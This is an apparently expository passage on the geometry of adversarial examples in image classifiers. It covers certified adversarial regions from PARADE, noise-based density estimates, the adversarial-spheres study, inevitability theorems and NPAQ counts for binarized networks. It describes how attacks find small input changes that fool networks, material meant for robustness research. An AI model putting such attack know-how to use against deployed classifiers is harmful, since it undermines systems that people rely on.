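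Moving all the adversarial images out of their wrong class took noise considerably stronger than the distortion that created them, especially for OverFeat. The unaltered images were even more stable. Individual images differed widely, which the averages don't show. For OverFeat, when the noise was as strong as the original distortion, nearly every image either kept its label in all 100 draws of the noise or lost it in all 100.

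This rules out isolated points for the images tested, but it doesn't show that the regions are wide in every direction. An OverFeat input has 146,523 numbers, so noise of the same length as the original distortion typically moves the image towards or away from a given flat boundary by only 1/383 of that length. An adversarial image slightly past the boundary could therefore stay adversarial under such noise, even if a much smaller change in the right direction would correct it. The linear classifier's results were much as expected for a flat boundary. Weak noise returned more of its adversarial images to the correct class than it did for the convolutional MNIST network, but under strong noise more of the linear classifier's images stayed adversarial.

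### Counting directions

Another way to describe a region's width is to count the independent directions that lead into it. In *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples*, Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues (2017) search for orthogonal (mutually perpendicular) directions. Their most successful method uses the gradient and treats the network as approximately linear near the original input.

The geometry of a flat boundary limits how many such directions there can be. Suppose that the boundary lies at distance $d$ and a change may have length $\varepsilon$. A change in a given direction crosses the boundary only if the part of it that points straight at the boundary is at least $d$, which is a share $d/\varepsilon$ of its length. For orthogonal directions, the squares of these shares add up to at most 1, by an extension of Pythagoras's theorem. The number of directions $k$ therefore satisfies

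$$k \leq \left(\frac{\varepsilon}{d}\right)^2.$$

Near a flat boundary, if changes to an input may be twice as long as the shortest one that causes a misclassification, up to four orthogonal directions also cause one. If changes may be ten times as long, up to 100 directions do. The number of directions therefore depends mostly on how close the boundary is.

*Ensemble Adversarial Training* (Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues, 2017) counts adversarial directions for three versions of Inception v3, a network that classifies photographs, using 500 correctly classified images for each version. The search stopped at 100 directions per image. For the standard version, it found more than 50 directions for 30 per cent of the images. A later review, *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019), reports that a large share of the directions found in this line of research also fooled a second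 network.

The second version had been through adversarial training, in which a network learns from adversarial examples with their correct labels. At the two larger of three permitted sizes of change, the search found no adversarial directions for about 80 per cent of images, but at least 90 directions for most of the rest. The 80 per cent figure may be too high, because adversarial training can cause gradient masking, in which a network's gradients no longer point towards its errors. A search that follows the gradient then misses errors that exist. The third version was also trained on adversarial examples made for other networks, and only a small fraction of its images had many adversarial directions.

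Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026), in *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, object that the directions in this earlier work are no longer orthogonal once pixel values are clipped to the valid range. Their search keeps the directions orthogonal and the pixel values valid at the same time.

### The boundary in fifty dimensions

Paiton and colleagues took 100 CIFAR-10 images, ten for each label, all of which their networks classified correctly. For each image they searched for the nearest point on the decision boundary, then for the nearest point in a direction orthogonal to the first, and so on up to 50 directions. These directions span a 50-dimensional slice of the 3,072-dimensional input space. To test the space between them, they drew 100 random directions within the slice and measured the distance to the boundary along each.

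The distance to the boundary rose most over the first few directions and slowly after that. Between the chosen directions, the boundary was usually about as close, but in a few cases it was much farther away. For normally trained networks, the changes to the input were still hard to see at the fiftieth direction.

A linear classifier could not produce this result. With ten labels, it has nine flat boundaries around an image, one for each wrong label. After nine steps of the search, every remaining orthogonal direction would be parallel to all nine boundaries and would never reach an error. The boundaries of real networks must therefore bend around the image or consist of many separate pieces. Goodfellow and colleagues were right that the errors are not isolated points, but linearity alone does not explain the shape of the error regions.

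Adversarial training flattened the boundary, moved it farther from the images, and made its distance more even across the slice. The training method affected distance and curvature much more than the choice of network or its accuracy did. For eight of the ten labels, the wrong labels near an image also became more evenly mixed. Paiton and colleagues measure this by entropy, which is higher when no label dominates. The entropy rose from 1.41 to 1.98 for deer but fell from 1.74 to 1.39 for ships.

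Paiton and colleagues conclude that their results contradict the idea that adversarial examples are isolated. The evidence is good for the slices they examined, but they chose those slices because the boundary was close there. They also left out directions in which the boundary lay beyond the valid range of pixel values, keeping at least 40 per cent of the sampled directions for normally trained networks and at least 60 per cent for adversarially trained ones. The boundary is probably far away in many of the omitted directions, so the reported distances may be too short for the slice as a whole. The distances also don't measure how far the errors extend beyond the boundary.

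### Proving that a whole region is adversarial

In all of these experiments, researchers check individual inputs and infer what lies between them. PARADE (Provably Robust Adversarial Examples) instead constructs certified adversarial regions, which are connected sets of inputs on which a verifier has proved that the network always errs. Dimitrov and colleagues used this program to obtain the figure of $10^{573}$.

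PARADE first collects adversarial examples that share one wrong label. For changes in brightness, it takes 5,000 of them from two attack programs and fits a box around them. This box usually also contains inputs that the network classifies correctly. PARADE then shrinks the box until the verifier can prove that the network gives every input inside it that same wrong label.

A toy example with two pixels shows how the shrinking works. Each pixel has a brightness $x_1$ or $x_2$ from 0 to 10, and the outer box contains all 11 × 11 = 121 images. Suppose the verifier proves that the wrong label leads by at least

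$$2x_1 + x_2 - 7.5.$$

This bound is lowest when both pixels are 0, where it equals −7.5, so the proof fails. If $x_1$ must be at least 4, the lowest value is 0.5 and the proof succeeds. The box then has seven values for $x_1$ and eleven for $x_2$, or 77 images. A simpler method that trims every side equally would have to remove three levels from each side, leaving 5 × 5 = 25 images.

For a real image, PARADE decides which sides to move using linear programming, a standard method for optimising a linear quantity under linear constraints. It maximises the sum of the widths because the volume is much harder to maximise. Some pixels may end up with a single permitted value while most keep a wide range.

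The verifier's bound gets tighter as the box shrinks, so cutting the box in one step, as in the toy example, would remove more than necessary. PARADE first cuts for an improvement of only about 1 per cent of the amount by which the proof falls short, then runs the verifier again and cuts further. It stops at the first box for which the proof succeeds.

The number of images in the final box is the product of the numbers of values that each pixel can take. If the colour number $j$ can take any whole value from $l_j$ to $u_j$, the box contains

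$$N_{\text{box}} = \prod_{j=1}^{n} (u_j - l_j + 1)$$

images, and this number is the proved lower bound on the adversarial count.

A box fits a slanted boundary badly. In the toy example, if the verifier's bound is exact, the network errs on 101 of the 121 images, and the box of 77 misses 24 of them. So PARADE can also build a polyhedron, a region with flat sides at any angle. It starts from the outer box and cuts off corners with planes, without cutting into the certified inner box. Counting the images inside a polyhedron exactly is computationally hard (Dimitrov 2022, *Generating provably robust adversarial examples*), so PARADE instead gives a lower and an upper limit, the sizes of a box inside the polyhedron and a box around it. In the toy example, these limits would be 77 and 121.

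### How large the certified regions are

Dimitrov and colleagues tested PARADE on the first 100 test images of each collection, leaving out those the network already misclassified. The next table compares PARADE with the simpler method that trims every side equally. Sizes are medians over the regions, and the limits on change are on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Network | Largest change per number | Regions certified | Equal trimming | PARADE box | Upper limit for polyhedron |
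|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, fully connected | 0.045 | 53 of 53 | $10^{24}$ | $10^{121}$ | $10^{191}$ |
| MNIST, small convolutional | 0.12 | 32 of 32 | $10^{339}$ | $10^{494}$ | $10^{561}$ |
| MNIST, large convolutional | 0.05 | 28 of 29 | $10^{9}$ | $10^{137}$ | $10^{173}$ |
| CIFAR-10, small convolutional | 0.006 | 44 of 44 | $10^{360}$ | $10^{486}$ | $10^{543}$ |
| CIFAR-10, large convolutional | 0.008 | 36 of 36 | $10^{380}$ | $10^{573}$ | $10^{654}$ |

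The best-known figure comes from the last row, which covers an adversarially trained network with about 62,000 neurons. The network classified 60 of the 100 images correctly, and the attacks succeeded on 25 of those. Each of the 36 regions belongs to a pair of an image and a wrong label, so some images have more than one region. PARADE found a region for every pair, in just under seven minutes on average. The typical box contains about $10^{573}$ images, and the typical polyhedron contains between $10^{573}$ and $10^{654}$.

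A region can contain this many images even if hardly any of the values in an image vary by more than one level. If 1,904 of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image can each take two neighbouring levels and the rest are fixed, there are already $2^{1904}$, or about $10^{573}$, possible images. A region this large can still be a negligible part of the perturbation set.

The proofs settle the dispute over isolated points for these networks. A box is connected because a straight line between any two of its points stays inside it, and every point on that line is adversarial. Smaller pockets may exist elsewhere, but the attacks led to a large region for all but one of the 194 pairs.

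The total number of adversarial inputs near these images remains unknown. The upper limit of $10^{654}$ applies to only one polyhedron. The lower bound depends heavily on the method. On the large MNIST network, PARADE's typical box is $10^{128}$ times as large as the one from equal trimming, although the network and the attacks are the same. On another MNIST network, Dimitrov and colleagues found that PARADE's typical region contained $10^{184}$ images, compared with $10^{46}$ for an earlier program by Liu and colleagues. A better verifier or another shape could raise the bound further for the same network.

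It is also unclear whether an image's certified regions are connected to each other. A region that the network classifies as "cat" cannot overlap one that it classifies as "dog", but both could be parts of a single larger adversarial region, joined by inputs that PARADE did not certify.

Sampling cannot replace the proof. Dimitrov and colleagues adapted an existing method that accepts a region if at least 90 per cent of randomly sampled inputs are adversarial. They tested it on digits that had been rotated, rescaled and sheared (slanted sideways), so each region was a three-dimensional box, with one dimension for each kind of change. The method produced 24 regions in which, on average, 95.5 per cent of the samples were adversarial. The researchers then examined a smaller box, with sides a tenth as long, in the corner of each region closest to the unaltered image. In 14 of the 24 corners,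 fewer than half of the samples were adversarial, and in nine of them none were. Such a corner makes up a thousandth of the region's volume, so it barely affects the average.

### Rotated and rescaled images

PARADE's largest median lower bound, $10^{599}$, is for geometric changes to an image. Some individual regions for brightness changes are larger, including one of about $10^{708}$ images on the small MNIST network. For the geometric changes on the small CIFAR-10 network, Dimitrov and colleagues allowed rotations of up to 2.5 degrees, changes in size of up to 10 per cent and a slight shear, so three numbers describe each altered image. PARADE shrinks a box of possible values for these numbers until the verifier proves that the network errs on every combination left in the box. It succeeded for all 29 pairs of an image and a wrong label.

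The figure of $10^{599}$ comes from counting the images in a polyhedron in the space of pixel values. The verifier constructs the polyhedron to enclose every altered image that these combinations produce, then proves that the network misclassifies every image inside it. Dimitrov and colleagues find that the polyhedron typically contains between $10^{599}$ and $10^{1173}$ images. Almost none of these is an exact rotated, rescaled and sheared copy of the original, and most differ from such a copy by small changes to individual pixels. Even if each of the three numbers could take every value that a 32-bit format can represent, there would be fewer than $2^{96}$, or about $8 \times 10^{28}$, exact copies.

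### How many regions surround an image?

*Multi-attacks* (Fort, 2023) estimates the number of separate adversarial regions around an image, rather than the number of inputs in one region. The estimate is based on an attack that adds the same change to many images, adjusted until the network gives each image its own randomly chosen wrong label. With ResNet50, a network that distinguishes 1,000 kinds of object, the attack worked for every image in batches of up to about 160, at a resolution of 224 by 224 pixels.

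To turn this into a count, Fort uses a toy model. Suppose that each image has $N$ regions within reach, and that moving to one of them gives a random label out of $C$. A change that takes one image into a region has a chance of $1/C$ of giving it the intended label. For $n$ images at once, the chance is $(1/C)^n$. To expect at least one success among $N$ possible changes, we need

$$N \left(\frac{1}{C}\right)^n \geq 1, \quad\text{or}\quad N \geq C^n.$$

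With 1,000 labels and 160 images, this gives $10^{480}$ regions. Fort states the result more loosely, as 10 to a power on the order of 100, and calls for a more rigorous theory.

The formula can fail even when the attack works perfectly. Suppose a network has two labels, and each of 160 images has a single flat boundary nearby, so only two regions are within reach of each image. If the boundaries face in independent directions, we can find one change that moves each image to whichever side we choose, because the change has 150,528 adjustable colour numbers and only 160 conditions to meet. The toy model would then give at least $2^{160}$, or about $10^{48}$, regions around each image instead of two. The many label combinations come from differences between the images, so they don't measure the number of regions around any one image.

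The changes are also larger than those in most research on adversarial examples, which often limits the change in each colour value to 8 of 255 levels, so many of the regions that Fort's attack reaches may lie outside the usual limits. One of Fort's control experiments suggests that the regions are fairly broad. Fort made 64 noisy copies of a single image and tried to find one change that, added to every copy, would give each a different label. The attack failed when the noise was weak, because the copies moved through the same regions together. They behaved like 64 unrelated images only when the noise was so strong that the network no longer recognised the original.

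Fort also used other constructions to find several regions around one image directly. In one, he looked for a change to a picture of an airplane that gives a new label each time its strength increases by one step. This worked for five steps, and the labels also held between steps. A straight line from this image therefore passes through at least five regions with different wrong labels. However, the changes needed were large at 32 by 32 pixels.

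## Can there be vast numbers of adversarial inputs at a negligible density?

The typical region that PARADE certified on the large CIFAR-10 network holds $10^{573}$ adversarial images, but these make up only about one part in $10^{1574}$ of the perturbation set. The limit on change for that network was 0.008 on a scale from 0 to 1, and Dimitrov and colleagues define their regions so that every point lies within this limit. One brightness level is about 0.0039 on the same scale, so each colour value can move by up to two levels in either direction and has five options. With 3,072 colour values, the perturbation set contains

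$$5^{3072} \approx 10^{2147}$$

images, and dividing $10^{573}$ by this number gives $10^{-1574}$. Values close to 0 or 255 have fewer options, but even if every value in the image were exactly 0 or 255, the region's share would be only $10^{-893}$.

A region can contain more images than another but make up a smaller share of the images within the limit. On the small CIFAR-10 network, where the limit of 0.006 allows a change of only one level, the typical region contains $10^{486}$ images, a share of about $10^{-980}$. The region on the large network contains $10^{87}$ times as many images, but its share is $10^{594}$ times smaller.

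These figures are the shares of the perturbation set that single regions fill, not adversarial densities. In 3,072 dimensions, almost any box inside the set fills a negligible share of it. The box of $10^{573}$ images keeps a geometric mean of about 31 per cent of the options for each colour value. A box that kept 99 per cent of the range of every value would fill only $0.99^{3072}$, or about $4 \times 10^{-14}$, of the set.

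The density can therefore be far higher than the share of the set that a single box fills. The classifier described earlier, which errs when the changes to an input's 784 pixels, each at most $r$, add up to more than $48.5\,r$, has a density of about 0.13 per cent. The largest box that fits inside the adversarial part lets each pixel change by between $0.062\,r$ and $r$, which is 47 per cent of its range. That box fills about $10^{-258}$ of the set, which is $10^{255}$ times smaller than the true density.

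The proof for the large CIFAR-10 network is also compatible with a density of either $10^{-1574}$ or several per cent. If the density were one in a billion, there would be $10^{2138}$ adversarial images around the original, and the certified region would contain only a tiny fraction of them.

### Finer brightness levels

As with other rounded inputs, finer steps raise the count but usually hardly change the density. If a new image format splits each of the 256 levels in two, each colour value in the perturbation set has ten options instead of five, and the set grows from $10^{2147}$ to $10^{3072}$ images. If the adversarial regions are broad compared with one level, the number of adversarial images grows by about the same factor,

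$$2^{3072} \approx 10^{925}.$$

Halving the step multiplies both numbers by about $2^d$, where $d$ is the number of values in the input. Going from 8 to 16 bits per value splits each level into 256 and multiplies the count by about $10^{7398}$.

The density is less stable for thin regions. If a region contains only one level of some of the colour values, the new levels on either side may be classified correctly, and its share of the inputs then falls as the steps get finer.

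### From a density to a distance

A tiny density can still put an adversarial input very close to the original. The simplest case is a flat decision boundary and Gaussian noise that changes each value independently with standard deviation $s$. In the direction of the boundary, the noise also has standard deviation $s$, however many values the image has. If a share $p$ of noisy copies crosses the boundary, its distance from the original is

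$$d = s\,\Phi^{-1}(1-p),$$

where $\Phi^{-1}(1-p)$ is the normal quantile, the number that a standard normal variable exceeds with probability $p$. The total length of the noise, by contrast, grows with the number of values $n$ and is typically about $s\sqrt{n}$. For a CIFAR-10 image this is $55\,s$.

| Density under noise | Distance to a flat boundary | Typical noise length divided by this distance |
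|---|---|---|
| 1% | $2.3\,s$ | 24 |
| 0.1% | $3.1\,s$ | 18 |
| $10^{-9}$ | $6.0\,s$ | 9 |
| $10^{-100}$ | $21.3\,s$ | 2.6 |

Cutting the error rate by a factor of ten million, from 1 per cent to one in a billion, puts the boundary only 2.6 times as far away.

*Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (Ford, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019) works through the case of a 1 per cent error rate in noise with $s = 0.1$. The nearest error is at distance 0.23, while typical noise on a CIFAR-10 image has length 5.54. In three dimensions, the noise would typically have length 0.17, so the nearest error would be farther away than most noisy copies. On a CIFAR-10 image, this noise typically moves a colour value by about 25 levels, whereas a change of length 0.23, spread evenly over the image, moves each value by about one level.

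Real decision boundaries are not flat, so Ford and colleagues tested how well the formula predicts the distance to the nearest error. For each test image, they found the noise level at which the network got 1 per cent of noisy copies wrong, then used an attack to search for the nearest error. They tested several CIFAR-10 and ImageNet networks, some trained normally, some trained on noisy images and one trained on adversarial examples. For most images, the distance to the error found was close to the prediction for a flat boundary. The adversarially trained network deviated most, with errors farther away than predicted.

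Individual images fit the formula less closely. With noise of $s = 0.08$ on an ImageNet photograph of a panda, 0.1 per cent of the noisy copies were labelled "miniature poodle". From that rate, the formula puts the boundary at a distance of 0.246, and an attack aimed at the same label found an error at 0.189. Typical noise had length 31.4. But an attack free to choose any label found an error at 0.024, labelled "indri", a kind of lemur. A flat boundary that close would put 38 per cent of noisy copies on the wrong side, so either many copies were labelled "indri" or the boundary bends away sharply.

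An adversarially trained MNIST network was a clear exception. It resisted small attacks better than a normal network but made no fewer errors on noisy images. Ford and colleagues attribute this to a decision boundary that is far from flat.

### Without assuming a flat boundary

Concentration of measure gives a similar result for an error region of any shape. In many high-dimensional spaces, most points lie close to any set that is not extremely small. For Gaussian noise, the precise statement is the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, which Ford and colleagues take from a 1975 paper by Borell. If the network errs on a share $p$ of noisy copies, with $p$ below one half, then the median distance from a noisy copy to the nearest error is at most

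$$s\,\Phi^{-1}(1-p).$$

This is the same expression as before, and a flat boundary attains it exactly. So among all error regions with the same density, the one beyond a flat boundary is farthest from the typical noisy copy. The fuller form of the inequality covers nearly all copies. At a density of $10^{-9}$, half of the noisy copies have an error within $6.0\,s$, and 99 per cent have one within $8.3\,s$.

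The inequality requires no assumption about the boundary's shape, but it applies to the noisy copies, not to the original image. Suppose a CIFAR-10 network errs exactly when the noise is longer than $57.1\,s$, which happens for about 1 per cent of copies. The original is then $57.1\,s$ from the nearest error, although the typical noisy copy is only about $1.7\,s$ from one. We need some knowledge of the boundary's shape, such as the measurements by Ford and colleagues, to conclude that the original has an error nearby.

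They also tested the bound directly by making 1,000 noisy copies of each test image, searching for an error near each copy and taking the median distance. For all five networks tested, the median was close to the maximum that the inequality allows. The true median may be further below that maximum, because the search can miss the nearest error and so overstate the distance. Adversarial training increased the distance on CIFAR-10, but mainly by lowering the error rate in noise.

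Such errors are hard to eliminate, even by training on noise. A CIFAR-10 network that Ford and colleagues trained with noise of $s = 0.15$ reached 99.9 per cent accuracy on its noisy training images but only 77.5 per cent on noisy test images.

### Two spheres in 500 dimensions

The same geometry applies when the density is the error rate over all inputs of a class instead of the share of errors around one image. Gilmer, Metz and colleagues studied this in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples* (2018), using an artificial task in which the correct answer is always known. Each input is a point on one of two concentric spheres in 500 dimensions, with radii 1 and 1.3, and the network has to decide which sphere the point is on.

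"Adversarial Spheres" trained a network with two hidden layers of 1,000 neurons on 50 million random points to tell which of two concentric spheres a point lies on. The network then classified 20 million new points without error. An attack still found errors by moving points along their own sphere, which leaves the correct answer unchanged. On the inner sphere, the average distance from a random point to the nearest error found was 0.18, whereas the closest two of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart.

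Gilmer and colleagues prove that no network can avoid this if it makes any appreciable share of errors. If a network errs on a share $\mu$ of the inner sphere, the average distance to the nearest error is at most about

$$\frac{\Phi^{-1}(1-\mu)}{\sqrt{n}}$$

in $n$ dimensions. The best arrangement gathers all the errors into a single cap around one pole. In high dimensions, nearly all of a sphere's surface lies close to its equator, so even a small cap has to reach almost that far down and comes close to most points. In 500 dimensions, an error rate of 1 per cent limits the average distance to 0.10, and one error in ten million limits it to 0.23. At one in $10^{20}$ the limit would still be only about 0.4.

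To see how close real networks come to the limit, the researchers trained 60 networks, with four random starts for each combination of three designs and five training-set sizes. Wherever errors were common enough to measure their rate, the distance was close to the theoretical maximum. The errors were therefore spread about as favourably as possible, and only a lower error rate could have moved them farther away.

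One of the three designs shows how a network can be almost always right for the wrong reasons. It squares its internal signals, so its decision boundary is an ellipsoid, and researchers can check it exactly from 500 coefficients $\alpha_i$. After a rotation of the input, the network places a point $z$ on the outer sphere if

$$\sum_{i=1}^{500} \alpha_i z_i^2 > 1.$$

The network makes no errors if every coefficient lies between 0.59 and 1. For a typical point on the inner sphere, each $z_i^2$ is about 1/500, so the sum of the $z_i^2$ weighted by the coefficients is close to the coefficients' average. Coefficients that are too high and too low cancel out, and the network classifies the point correctly. A point on the inner sphere that lies along a single axis with a coefficient above 1 is misclassified, because the other coefficients don't contribute to its sum.

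This network made no errors in 20 million tests after training on a million points, but most of its coefficients were outside the permitted range. The paper gives two sets of figures: 325 faulty coefficients with an estimated error rate of $10^{-20}$, and 394 with a rate of $10^{-11}$. With an unlimited supply of training points, all 500 coefficients were correct and the network had no adversarial examples. The theorem therefore guarantees nearby errors only for networks that make some errors, and a perfect network exists for this task.

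### Robust to noise but not to attack

Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *How adversarial attacks can disrupt seemingly stable accurate classifiers*, measured the same gap on ordinary image collections. They trained networks to tell two classes apart, such as aeroplanes and cats, and attacked each image. For each image that was vulnerable to the attack, they then tried 2,000 random changes, each no longer than a fixed multiple of the smallest successful attack. The next table gives medians over the pairs of classes, for test images. The last three columns show how many of the vulnerable images were misclassified after at least one random change.

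| Images | Open to attack | Fail at up to 2 times the length | Up to 5 times | Up to 10 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 90% | 0.17% | 2.6% | 41% |
| Fashion MNIST (clothing) | 53% | 0.09% | 13% | 57% |
| German traffic signs | 77% | 0.36% | 5.1% | 36% |

On two standard ImageNet networks, attacks succeeded on 94 and 97 per cent of images, but random changes up to ten times as long as the attacks' changes caused errors on only 2.5 and 1.4 per cent of these images. Sutton and colleagues prove that, for a flat boundary, the chance that a random change causes an error falls exponentially with the number of dimensions if the length of the change stays at a fixed multiple of the distance to the boundary. Adding random noise during training barely reduced the success of attacks on CIFAR-10 and lowered accuracy considerably.

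A flat boundary does not account for all of these numbers. For CIFAR-10 at ten times the attack's length, a random change would cross such a boundary with a probability of $1.4 \times 10^{-8}$. We would then expect about one image in 35,000 to fail at least once in 2,000 tries, but 41 per cent did. The mismatch in distance is much smaller, because an image that fails about once in 2,000 tries would fit a flat boundary at 0.6 times the distance that the attack found. The attack may have missed a closer error, or the image may have other boundaries nearby. Density changes so steeply with distance that getting the distance wrong by less than a factor of two can make the predicted density wrong by a factor of tens of thousands.

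### Inevitability theorems

Gilmer and colleagues' theorem does not apply to a perfect classifier, but Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, prove one that does. They treat an image as a point in a cube whose sides run from 0 to 1, with one dimension per colour value. A classifier divides the cube among its labels, and at least one label covers no more than half of it. The theorem concerns random images from the class with that label. With a probability of at least

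$$1 - U\,\frac{e^{-\pi\varepsilon^2}}{2\pi\varepsilon},$$

such an image is either misclassified already or can be moved to another label by a change of length at most $\varepsilon$. Shafahi and colleagues print the exponent as $-2\pi\varepsilon^2$, but their own lemma gives $-\pi\varepsilon^2$. The number $U$ measures how concentrated the class is. It is the highest probability density of the class anywhere in the cube, and its smallest possible value is 1, for images spread evenly over the whole cube.

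With $U = 1$ and $\varepsilon = 1$, the probability is 99.3 per cent, however many dimensions the cube has. For a CIFAR-10 image, a change of length 1 amounts to fewer than five brightness levels per colour value. The proof again uses concentration of measure. The other labels together cover at least half of the cube, and nearly every point in the cube lies close to any set that large.

But images spread evenly over the cube would look like static. If the images of a class kept each of the 3,072 colour values within an interval covering 90 per cent of its range, $U$ would be at least $0.9^{-3072}$, or about $10^{140}$. The theorem would then guarantee nothing even for changes of length 10, equivalent to changing every value by 46 levels. Shafahi and colleagues acknowledge this limit and call the question in their title ill-posed, because the answer depends on the data, the attacker's strength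 and how changes are measured.

The theorem is also very weak when the limit is on the change to each value, as in PARADE. Suppose a classifier only checks whether one particular pixel is brighter than 0.5. If no value may change by more than 0.008, an attacker can change the label only when that pixel is within 0.008 of the threshold. If images are spread evenly over the cube, this is true of 1.6 per cent of them.

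Shafahi and colleagues separated the effect of dimension from that of the data by enlarging MNIST digits, replacing each pixel with a square block of identical pixels. They prove that this scales all distances in proportion to the image's width but otherwise leaves the best achievable robustness unchanged. Normally trained networks still became much easier to fool on the larger digits. After adversarial training, the change needed to fool the network doubled each time the width doubled, as the theorem predicts. The extra vulnerability of the normally trained networks therefore came from their training and was not an unavoidable result of having more pixels.

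Shafahi and colleagues then compared digits of 56 by 56 pixels, which have 3,136 values, with CIFAR-10 images, which have 3,072. Networks trained on CIFAR-10 were far easier to fool, with or without adversarial training. The researchers suggest that photographs vary more than digits and so have a lower $U$.

### Do real images meet the assumptions?

The main reply to these theorems is that real images are too concentrated for them to apply. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues cite a result by Pal and colleagues that a robust classifier can exist only if at least one class has nearly all of its probability in a part of the cube whose volume shrinks exponentially with the number of dimensions. In that case $U$ grows exponentially, and the guarantee of Shafahi and colleagues can become vacuous. This concentration is not sufficient for a robust classifier to exist, because the classes must also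 be far enough apart.

Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues looked for this kind of concentration in photographs. They downscaled high-resolution images in steps, which changed the number of pixels but not the subject. The volume each class occupied shrank exponentially as the number of dimensions grew, which undermines the assumption behind most of the inevitability theorems.

Attacks still became easier as the resolution rose. The mean squared change per pixel needed for a given success rate fell steadily, both for standard networks and for networks built to be robust. Forcing a particular wrong label took only a little more change than causing any error, and the difference narrowed at higher resolutions. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues leave open whether the cause is how high-dimensional geometry interacts with real data or the design of the networks.

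Some recent theory points to the network's design, because it makes no assumption about the data. It concerns networks with random weights, as they are before training. Such a network has learned nothing, so its labels can't be right or wrong, and an adversarial example here means a nearby input with a different label. *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks* (Daniely, 2025) applies an isoperimetric inequality to rotations of the input. In one version of the theorem, only the first layer has to be random, provided that the neurons respond symmetrically to positive and negative signals. If that layer connects to all 3,072 values of an input, then with a probability of 95 per cent there is an input with a different label at a distance of at most 20 per cent of the original's length.

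Daniely and Mehalel (2026), in *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations*, reduce the proven distance to an adversarial input to about $1/\sqrt{n}$ of the original input's length, up to a constant factor, where $n$ is the number of values in the input. No general result of this kind can do much better, since even a random flat boundary is typically about that far away. They also prove that a single step along the gradient finds an adversarial input at this distance with at least 95 per cent probability. Their proof covers networks of fixed depth with smooth neurons, which excludes the standard ReLU.

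Neither result on convolutional networks applies directly to ordinary photographs. Both need many channels (the numbers stored at each position of the image), and a colour photograph has only three. With four channels, Daniely's theorem would have to allow a change at least 3.8 times as long as the image itself to keep the same 95 per cent probability. Training also changes the weights, and it can remove every adversarial example when the data allow it, as it did in the networks that solved the two-spheres task perfectly.

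## Does a smaller adversarial set mean a more robust network?

It seems natural to call one network more robust than another if it has fewer adversarial inputs around the same images. Baluta and colleagues used NPAQ, their approximate counter for binarized networks, to compare four network designs and then to check whether two defences lowered the count.

### Four designs compared

The next table gives the average adversarial share for each design on digits of 10 by 10 pixels. Each average covers those of the 30 images for which NPAQ finished.

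| Neurons in internal layers | Accuracy | Up to 2 flips | 3 flips | 4 flips | 5 flips | Unfinished at 5 flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 76% | 11.10% | 16.47% | 17.48% | 22.27% | 0 |
| 50, 20 | 79% | 15.63% | 21.74% | 23.69% | 27.91% | 0 |
| 100, 50 | 80% | 10.25% | 14.85% | 16.28% | 24.04% | 4 |
| 200, 100, 100 | 88% | 13.15% | 16.03% | 21.17% | 38.70% | 17 |

At five flips, the most accurate network had the highest share of adversarial inputs and the least accurate had the lowest. Baluta and colleagues conclude that the least accurate network has fewer adversarial inputs than the other three. But at every smaller number of flips, the network with layers of 100 and 50 neurons had slightly fewer than the least accurate one.

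NPAQ's guarantee is too loose to confirm any ranking in this table. Each estimate may be off by a factor of 1.8 in either direction, so two estimates must differ by a factor of more than $1.8^2 = 3.24$ to establish which true count is higher. The largest gap in any column is a factor of 1.74. For example, at up to two flips, the first and third networks had average estimates of 561 and 518, but the true averages could be 312 and 932, or 1,010 and 288. The guarantee also applies to only one count at a time, with 80 per cent confidence. If the errors are independent, the chance that all 30 estimates behind an average are within a factor of 1.8 could be as low as 0.1 per cent.

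The estimates are probably much more accurate in practice, since a tighter tolerance changed the counts for the income formulas by only about 10 per cent. If errors of that size are typical, counting error can't explain a difference of more than about a fifth. In that case, the network with layers of 50 and 20 neurons has more adversarial inputs than the single-layer network at every number of flips. The difference between 561 and 518 is still too small to interpret.

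The ranking at five flips is also uncertain because of the unfinished images. If these had no adversarial inputs, the averages for the third and fourth networks would fall to 20.8 and 16.8 per cent, both below the single-layer network's 22.27 per cent. The data therefore do not establish that the most accurate network has the most adversarial inputs, or that the least accurate has the fewest.

### Did the defences lower the count?

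Baluta and colleagues also retrained each network with two forms of adversarial training. In the first, they made adversarial versions of the training images once, with up to two flips, and added them to the training data. In the second, they made new ones throughout the retraining and replaced half of each batch with them. They saved every network after one and after five passes through the data, which gave 16 hardened networks. They then counted the adversarial inputs within two flips of the same 30 images.

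In 11 of the 16 cases, the original network had fewer adversarial inputs than the hardened one. Baluta and colleagues take this as support for an earlier suggestion that binarized networks are more robust without adversarial training. But a fair coin would give at least 11 heads in 16 tosses about one time in ten. The cases are also not independent, because each original network appears in four of them.

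The sizes of the differences support the claim better than the tally does. In eight cases the hardened network's count was higher by a factor of more than 1.25, and it was never lower by that much. NPAQ's guarantee cannot confirm even these differences, but an exact count could. Only 5,051 images lie within two flips of each original, so an ordinary computer could check all 20 networks on all 30 originals in seconds, with about three million runs.

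Even exact counts would not show that the defences caused the increase. The hardened networks had up to five more passes of training than the originals, and the single-layer network's accuracy rose from 76 per cent to between 82 and 84 per cent. A fair control would retrain the original for the same number of passes on unaltered images. The count also changed a great deal during retraining. Under the second defence, the single-layer network had 615 adversarial inputs after one pass and 960 after five.

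### Two networks that change places

A ranking of networks by exact counts can still depend on the size of the perturbation set. Suppose two networks classify the same 10 by 10 black-and-white image correctly. Network T makes a mistake whenever one particular pixel is flipped, regardless of the others. Network U makes a mistake whenever at least three pixels in a certain group of 30 are flipped.

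| | Network T | Network U |
|---|---|---|
| Distance to the nearest adversarial input | 1 flip | 3 flips |
| Adversarial inputs within 2 flips | 100 | 0 |
| Within 3 flips | 4,951 | 4,060 |
| Within 4 flips | 161,800 | 315,665 |
| Within 5 flips | 3,926,176 | 12,181,421 |
| Density within 5 flips | 4.9% | 15.3% |
| Failure rate if each pixel flips with probability 1% | 1.0% | 0.33% |
| Failure rate if each pixel flips with probability 5% | 5.0% | 18.8% |

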